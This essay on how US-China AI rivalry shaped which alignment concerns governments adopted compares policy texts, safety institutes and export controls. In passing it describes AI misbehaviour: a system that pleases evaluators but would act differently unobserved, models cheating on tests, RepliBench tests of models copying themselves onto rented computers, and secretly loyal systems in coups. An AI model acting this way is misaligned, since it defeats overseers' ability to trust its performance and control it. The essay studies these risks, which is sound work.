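In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker and colleagues argue that states could eventually use six largely independent methods to verify compliance, including security features built into chips, separate devices attached to them, and protection for whistleblowers. A state that wanted to cheat would have to defeat all six at once. Much of the equipment still needs development, and governments would have to test it against expert attackers before they trusted it.

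Distrust of the hardware may be harder to overcome. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspicions that its H20 chips had hidden features that could track their location or shut them down. Nvidia denied this. Chinese officials can suspect that a monitoring feature that reassures Washington is a tool for sabotage, and Americans would have the same suspicion about a Chinese device in their data centres. The two countries would probably have to design the devices together and let each other take apart randomly chosen samples. They would also need to agree on how to count and monitor the chips that Huawei designs.

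### How the predictions fared

Advocates of primacy predicted that rivals would not accept real limits on AI, and so far they have not. This supports Aschenbrenner's argument less than it appears to, because he expected a treaty to fail through cheating and neither government has formally proposed one to the other. In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. The absence of limits may therefore reflect his preferences rather than what was possible. Dodge and Hochberg's claim that China would cheat while America complied is also untested, because neither country has yet made a commitment that the other could verify.

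Supporters of arms control can point to the pledge on nuclear launch and the incident channel, which both fit the stag hunt model. In October 2023, Kissinger and Allison urged private talks between the two leaders, and such talks followed. But the joint group of scientists they wanted does not exist, and nobody has begun negotiating an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Trager's view that arms control rarely limits the powerful fits the record best, because every text both countries endorsed left them free to do almost everything they were already planning.

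Easy agreements sometimes lead to harder ones. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in June 1963 and signed the test ban that August, but they did not limit their missiles until 1972. By that standard, three years of modest results on AI are not a failure. They look worse to someone who expects AI to start improving itself within a year or two, since the governments have not yet agreed on what counts as an incident.

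The trade talks show that the two governments can each give up something they value. In about the six months before the Beijing summit of May 2026, as the DigiChina contributor noted, the United States eased some controls on AI chips, and China suspended its restrictions on rare earth exports until November 2026. Each side could see within weeks whether the other was keeping its side of the deal, and could reverse its own concession if not. Limits on superintelligence would be much harder to arrange this way, because a state that discovered cheating late might have no effective response left.

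Critics of the race framing expected it to undermine cooperation. Vance's speech in Paris and Trump's reason for avoiding guardrails both support that expectation. But Trump, who declared that whoever wins AI wins, held more high-level talks on AI with China in 2026 than Biden had held in four years. Racing language evidently does not stop leaders from talking, but it may limit what they can offer, because a president who has promised dominance will find it hard to explain a concession.

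Writers who think racing endangers every side predicted that governments would cooperate once they took loss of control seriously. The September agreement followed a summer of incidents with AI agents and weeks of public calls for tighter regulation. Both governments now talk about keeping AI under human control, but neither has slowed development for that reason. A shared rule on what developers must do before they release a powerful model would test the prediction better, because each government would have to accept possible delays to its own country's products. Abiri has proposed discussing such a rule, and Bessent has said he expects to exchange testing methods with China.

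## Which alignment concerns gained attention and which lost it

Since governments began treating AI as a contest between states, some alignment concerns have entered official policy and others have almost disappeared from it. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to tell each other about AI incidents, which are failures that have already become visible. Alignment researchers also worry about failures that nobody would report. A system might do its job well for years while pursuing an aim its developers never intended, or people might hand over so many decisions to machines that they could not take them back.

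### Five documents compared

Alignment started from a fairly weak position. In June 2016, the Pentagon already linked AI to great-power rivalry, but most of the government did not. That month, the White House science office held a workshop on AI safety and control. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* called the office's later report very promising because officials acknowledged the debate about AI risk and recommended research on long-term capabilities and how to manage them. But they also concluded that fears about superintelligence should have little effect on current policy.

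The table compares five later texts: the NSCAI's final report, the Bletchley Declaration, the US-China commission's proposal for a Manhattan Project, Trump's AI Action Plan, and the American and Chinese accounts of the September 2026 summit.

| Concern | NSCAI (2021) | Bletchley (2023) | AGI proposal (2024) | Action Plan (2025) | US-China texts (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reliability and testing** | A whole chapter | Testing of the most capable models | Nothing | Government testing, research on robustness | Nothing |
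| **Misuse** | Hackers, terrorists, hostile states | Cyberattacks, biotechnology, disinformation | Nothing | Cyberattacks, biological and other weapons | Nothing specific |
| **Theft of models** | Protection of American ideas, hardware and companies | Nothing | Nothing | Help for companies against hackers and insiders | Nothing |
| **Human control of weapons** | Only people may authorize nuclear strikes | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
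| **Misaligned goals** | A short passage | Alignment with human intent | Nothing | Not named, but research on how models work | Nothing |
| **Loss of control** | Mainly accidents and rapid escalation | "Unintended issues of control" | Nothing | Research on "AI control" | A channel for incidents, which neither side has defined |
| **Concentration of power** | Surveillance abroad, civil liberties at home | Nothing | Nothing | Only political bias in models | Nothing |

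These texts differ in length, so "nothing" does not always mean the same thing. The NSCAI wrote more than 750 pages, while the Chinese list of outcomes published by Xinhua has three sentences on AI. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, described the Chinese statement as light on details. The two governments also discussed more than they published. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, Xi told Trump that they should jointly guard against misuse.

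The US-China commission's silence is harder to excuse because it was proposing to build AGI. Its 32 recommendations never mention AI safety, alignment or evaluation. Where they refer to safety testing, they mean tests of medical devices from China, and what they want to align is investment restrictions with export controls. In a reply for the Future of Life Institute, Max Tegmark accused the commission of "scientific fraud" for suggesting that AGI was almost certainly controllable. The commissioners may instead have assumed that AGI could be controlled without examining the question, which would be less dishonest but would leave the same risk.

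The Action Plan promised global dominance, yet it also asked DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to lead work on interpretability (understanding how a model works inside) and AI control (limiting the damage a system can do even if its aims are wrong). It explained that developers often cannot say why a model produced a particular output, which makes models hard to use in defence and other settings where lives are at stake. The plan also used the word "alignment" in another sense, asking the government to evaluate Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points".

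Of the five texts, only the Bletchley Declaration presents alignment as a problem that governments share, partly because Britain had called the meeting to discuss safety. But the United States and China both signed it, so their rivalry did not prevent them from agreeing to that description in 2023.

### The NSCAI on testing and AGI

The NSCAI had given much the same reason for studying unreliable AI four years before the Action Plan, in a chapter summarized in its *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*. The commissioners took the term "justified confidence" from an international engineering standard, which holds that people need stronger grounds for trusting a system the more they depend on it. They treated unreliability mainly as an obstacle to adoption, writing that if AI systems often failed, "leaders will not adopt them, operators will not use them", Congress would not pay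 for them and the public would not support them.

The commissioners proposed substantial remedies. They wanted more federal research on security, robustness and interpretability, and systems that monitor their own components and handle errors as they happen. They thought the usual methods of testing military equipment could not show whether AI would work as intended, so agencies would need entirely new methods. Each agency critical to national security would appoint a full-time senior official for responsible AI, which only the Defense Department had at the time. Staff would also be able to raise concerns about irresponsible development.

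An agency that worries about adoption will catch some failures more easily than others. If an image-recognition system mistakes one truck in ten for a tank, soldiers will notice, complain and stop using it, so their commander has an obvious reason to demand repairs. But suppose a planning system gives excellent advice in every test because it has learned to please its evaluators, and would behave differently if nobody were checking. The better it performs, the more widely the agency will adopt it, and the commander has no obvious reason to question it. Interpretability research could help with both problems, so the commission's programme was useful for alignment even though it had another purpose.

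The NSCAI did not expect the second kind of failure to become urgent soon. Its *Draft Final Report* (January 2021) said that breakthroughs towards AGI were "decades away and in no way guaranteed", but that the United States should still work towards more human-like systems. The final version, published in March, said that more general AI might create new risks and require technical work to keep systems aligned with people's goals and values. This was an unusually early reference to alignment by an official American body, but the report gave it much less space than testing.

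In September 2020, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley also sent the commission a fuller version of the argument in a joint submission, *Comments on the National Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Associated Technologies*. The three groups argued that great-power competition could not be the only focus of American security thinking about AI. They listed a mismatch between a system's objectives and human goals among the possible causes of failure in power grids and nuclear command. Several of their requests have counterparts in the commission's recommendations.

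| What the safety groups requested | What the NSCAI recommended |
|---|---|
| Regular talks with allies and rivals about AI safety | Talks with Russia and China about AI and crisis stability |
| More federal money for research on safety and ethics | More federal money for security, robustness and interpretability |
| A presidential order on autonomous weapons, including a study of possible international bans | No global ban, but a pledge that people will authorize nuclear strikes |
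| Incentives for the Pentagon to put safety before speed | New methods of testing and senior officials for responsible AI |
| More attention to AGI in government forecasts | A short passage on AGI |

The submission may not have influenced any of these recommendations, since other people were asking for similar things. Still, comparing the two shows which parts of a broad safety programme a security commission found easy to accept. The commissioners favoured measures that would make American systems more dependable or a war less likely. They wanted American officials to discuss testing with China, mainly to explain how unsafe systems could start a conflict by accident. The safety groups had pictured something closer to Cold War scientific exchanges, in which researchers from both sides would learn from each other.

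The testing programme continued after the commission ended. A National Academies study for the Department of the Air Force quoted the commissioners on justified confidence. The reason for better testing was again adoption. The department's leaders had requested the study because they wanted to introduce AI quickly and at scale, which they had so far been slow to do.

### Who holds AI and whether anyone controls it

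Officials who see AI as a contest between states want to know who has it, while alignment researchers ask whether the people who have it can control it. The NSCAI applied the officials' view even to reliability, treating an engineering problem that every army faces partly as a difference between careful and careless countries. Its commissioners judged that the Pentagon's existing procedures could ensure safe autonomous weapons, and they found little evidence that America's competitors had equally rigorous ones.

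Alignment concerns tended to gain attention when the danger involved an outside adversary or when a state could benefit by acting without its rivals.

| Concern | Is an outside adversary part of the danger? | Does a state benefit by acting alone? | Attention since 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Misuse by enemies and criminals** | Yes | Yes | Rose |
| **Theft of models** | Yes | Yes | Rose |
| **Tracking of chips** | Yes | Yes | Rose |
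| **Human control of nuclear launch** | Yes | Partly | Rose |
| **Sudden loss of control** | Not necessarily | Partly | Rose as a security threat |
| **Alignment as a shared scientific problem** | No | Partly | Rose until 2023, then fell |
| **Joint safety research with rivals** | No | No | Remained rare between governments |
| **Slow loss of human influence** | No | Often not | Remained low |
| **Abuse of power at home** | No | Yes | Fell relative to abuse abroad |

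The last row suggests that whether a concern gains attention depends more on whether it involves an outside adversary than on whether a country can address it alone. The United States can limit its own government's use of AI without China's permission, but competition with China gives officials little reason to do so.

The security approach has succeeded most clearly in drawing attention to model theft. Anyone who copies a system's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, can run the system. In 2021, the NSCAI's *The Final Report* discussed protecting American "ideas, hardware, and companies". RAND researchers later identified 38 ways to steal weights and proposed the five-level security scale that others now use to rate AI companies. Protecting weights also helps with alignment, because a thief can remove a model's safeguards and some of the same barriers would slow down a model that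 tried to copy itself elsewhere. But secrecy makes it harder for outside researchers to find flaws.

In the Action Plan, the administration proposed exploring ways to verify the location of advanced chips so that officials could catch smugglers. Inspectors would need much the same information to check compliance with a limit on training. If the United States and China ever negotiate such a limit, part of the equipment for verifying it may already have been bought for export enforcement, though China would have to be willing to trust it.

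Loss of control was harder to frame as part of the rivalry between the United States and China. In September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives, Trump called existential fears about AI a "sick conspiracy" to help China. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* reports that the Chinese leadership and state-backed media accused Amodei of "fearmongering" to help the United States. Yet before the month ended, the two governments agreed on a channel for AI incidents, perhaps because an escaped system can look like a foreign attack.

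American safety advocates had already begun to present loss of control as a security problem. In June 2025, members of a House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party discussed the existential dangers of superintelligence at a hearing on why American AI must lead. That September, the Federation of American Scientists and the Future of Life Institute held a forum in the US Capitol on what increasingly capable AI meant for national security and global risk. A forum on how neural networks form goals would probably have attracted fewer people from Congress. The federation's *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026) turned the discussion into a set of policy options.

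### What dropped out

The NSCAI's draft shows how openness lost support. The commissioners called the open exchange of ideas a pillar of American innovation and noted that researchers collaborated across borders, but they argued that the difference between this system and China's put American leadership at risk. GCRI, FLI and CHAI had warned them that excessive barriers could damage American competitiveness and basic liberties. Laboratories share less about their most advanced methods, but the Action Plan supported openly released models because foreigners might build on them, which would make the models strategically valuable. Officials now tend to defend openness as a way to win users rather than as a way for scientists to check one another's work.

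Scientists have kept some cooperation going. In April 2025, researchers from the United States, China and elsewhere met in Singapore and agreed on *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. They looked for subjects on which competitors would benefit from working together, such as methods of measuring risk. Governments have been more selective about their partners. The international network of AI safety institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024, includes the United States, Britain, Japan and several others, but not China.

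The slow loss of human influence is even harder to frame as a contest between states. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) explain how people could lose control of their future without any system escaping or seizing power. Governments have had to take some account of their citizens because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If machines do this work, governments need people less, and citizens lose bargaining power even if they can still vote. Each step might look like a sensible gain in efficiency, and a channel for reporting incidents would give no warning because there would be nothing to report.

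Competition between states speeds up this process by giving each a reason to delegate more. The Future of Life Institute used this argument against the proposed AI Manhattan Project, warning that a race would create "every incentive to cede decisions and power to the AI itself". Realist theory is poorly suited to identifying the danger because it treats the state as the actor. A realist could judge a country equally powerful whether its people still govern it or it no longer needs them.

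Think tanks sometimes bring domestic effects back into the discussion by tying them to the rivalry between states. A CNAS report (2026) on AGI and competition between the United States and China assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists and examines what would follow. It recommends softening AGI's effects on society to keep social cohesion from deteriorating at home and abroad. This gives officials a strategic reason to help people who lose their jobs, but that reason would weaken if a country could remain powerful without those people's help.

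The NSCAI did discuss abuse of power at home. It devoted a chapter to privacy and civil rights, and its draft called for strong oversight and accountability. But the NSCAI opened the chapter with the spread of "techno-authoritarian governance" abroad and said the United States should serve as a beacon against it. Americans who fear surveillance by Washington can use this argument, since a country that spies on its citizens sets a poor example. The argument protects them less if officials decide that they need the same tools to defeat an authoritarian rival.

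Better alignment could make this danger worse, because a perfectly obedient system would not refuse to take part in a coup. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn in *AI-Enabled Coups* that some systems could even be secretly loyal to a small group. Researchers therefore have to decide whose instructions a system should follow, as well as how to make it follow them. The Bletchley signatories spoke of "human intent". The Trump administration wanted models to reflect American values, and Chinese rules for generative AI require core socialist values. Each government treats the question of whose instructions to follow as settled in its own favour, which leaves little room to ask whether its citizens agree.

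### The renamed institutes

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, three days after Vance's speech in Paris. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would work with the Home Office on criminal misuse.

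Much of the institute's research continued after it dropped the word "safety" from its name. Two months later, in April, it published *RepliBench*, a set of loss-of-control tests that measure whether a model could copy itself to other computers without permission. The best model had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts on 15 of the 20 kinds of task. It could start copies of itself on rented computers but struggled with the identity checks that some providers require.

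The British change narrowed the AI Security Institute's subject by dropping work on bias, but it did not end research on misaligned goals. In July, the institute launched the Alignment Project, which offered £15 million for research on making AI systems behave as people intend. Its partners included Canada's AI Safety Institute, Anthropic and Schmidt Sciences, a foundation created by Eric and Wendy Schmidt. Through it, Eric Schmidt, who had chaired the NSCAI, was helping to fund alignment research.

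The American institute changed more. In October 2024, President Biden instructed it to test whether models could help with cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, act maliciously on their own, or automate the development of other dangerous models. In June 2025, Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, complaining that others had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The new list of risks kept cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons but did not mention models acting on their own. The centre would also look for hidden access points in foreign systems and resist foreign regulation that burdened American companies.

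The list gave examples, so the omission did not prohibit work on autonomous systems. The centre's publications suggest a partial shift in emphasis. In September 2025, it compared DeepSeek's models with American ones on performance, security and how often they repeated misleading Chinese government narratives. In December, its staff described models that cheated on tests, for instance by looking up the answers online. A model that finds an unintended way to score well is a simple example of misalignment, but the centre presented this as a problem of measurement accuracy.

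An institute's new name is weak evidence of how its priorities changed. Britain kept most of its institute's technical work despite choosing a name that suggested a sharper break, while the United States redirected its institute towards commerce and foreign competitors. A better measure would be the share of staff and computing power that each institute spends on misuse, foreign models and loss of control, but neither government publishes enough detail to calculate it for the years before and after the renaming.

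### Export controls as domestic oversight

The Commerce Department also used export controls, a power designed for rivalry between states, to restrain an American company. On 12 June 2026, it forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) concluded that the government was in practice licensing models, although a presidential order that same month had called for a "voluntary framework" and disclaimed any licensing requirement.

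Export controls on AI models can become controls on release, because a system offered to the public online will have some foreign users. Congress has not passed a general law requiring approval for advanced models, and the administration had promised to remove regulatory barriers. The administration could still stop a release by treating the model as a potential export.

This is a mixed result for people who fear losing control of AI. The episode shows that a government can take a leading model off the market quickly and that the company will comply. But export law concerns who might obtain a technology and what they could do with it. It would clearly cover a model that helped foreign hackers, but it might not cover one with hidden aims unless those aims also threatened national security. Officials would also need tests that can detect such aims.

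The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release details of the voluntary framework. Without published standards, companies cannot plan for a review, outside scientists cannot judge whether the tests are any good, and an administration could use the review to punish a company that had offended it. A safety regulator could also abuse its power, but courts and legislators can more easily supervise an official who has to justify each decision under a public rule.

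### Was the contest the cause?

Industry interests are an alternative explanation, since companies usually prefer subsidies and voluntary testing to binding rules. The AI Now Institute argues that both Biden and Trump made the government the "chief enabler" of American companies racing to AGI, through investment, executive power and the decision not to regulate. Industry interests help explain why so many official measures are voluntary, but not the measures that cost companies money, such as the chip controls on Nvidia or the withdrawal of Anthropic's models.

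Party politics explains another part of the change. The Trump administration objected to work on misinformation and diversity, and removed both from the government's guidance on AI risk. But a Labour government renamed the British institute, and the US-China commission that ignored alignment was bipartisan and reported under Biden. Britain may have chosen the new name partly to please Washington, but it made its own decision to keep funding alignment research.

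The third explanation is that officials didn't worry about controlling AGI because they doubted it would arrive soon. This fits Sriram Krishnan and others in Trump's first group of AI advisers, but not the two commissions. If doubt about AGI were the main cause, the commission that took AGI more seriously should have said more about controlling it. Yet the US-China commission, which wanted a national programme to build AGI, did not mention alignment. The NSCAI mentioned alignment in its final report, even though its draft had put AGI decades away.

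Rivalry between states therefore probably influenced which safety worries governments took up, but it cannot explain why alignment had so little support initially, since the White House was already treating superintelligence as a distant matter in 2016. The rivalry also overlapped with the other causes, because companies used it to oppose regulation and politicians used it to attack opponents. Comparing published texts cannot completely separate these influences. Drafts and internal budget papers would help, particularly if they showed that officials removed an alignment programme because it might benefit China.

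Defenders of security language argue that it brought safety research money and political access that alignment had never won on its own. Some evidence supports them. The 2016 workshop did not lead to a large federal alignment programme, while the Action Plan included research on interpretability and control, though the rest of it was devoted to faster AI development. Members of Congress who would have ignored a seminar on machine learning listened to warnings about biological weapons and China. Security agencies also have secure buildings, people who know how to test dangerous technology, and budgets that survive changes of government.

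Britain complicates the argument, because safety language could evidently raise money too. In 2023, while Rishi Sunak was talking about safety and preparing for the Bletchley summit, the government committed £100 million to the task force that became the AI Safety Institute. But the task force's advisers included the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, as well as the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, so safety and security were never fully separate there.

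Security funders also support research that serves their own purposes. A defence agency will readily fund a method that makes its own systems dependable, but may hesitate to share it with a rival. Security budgets have no obvious place for research on whether citizens will keep their political influence once governments no longer need their work.
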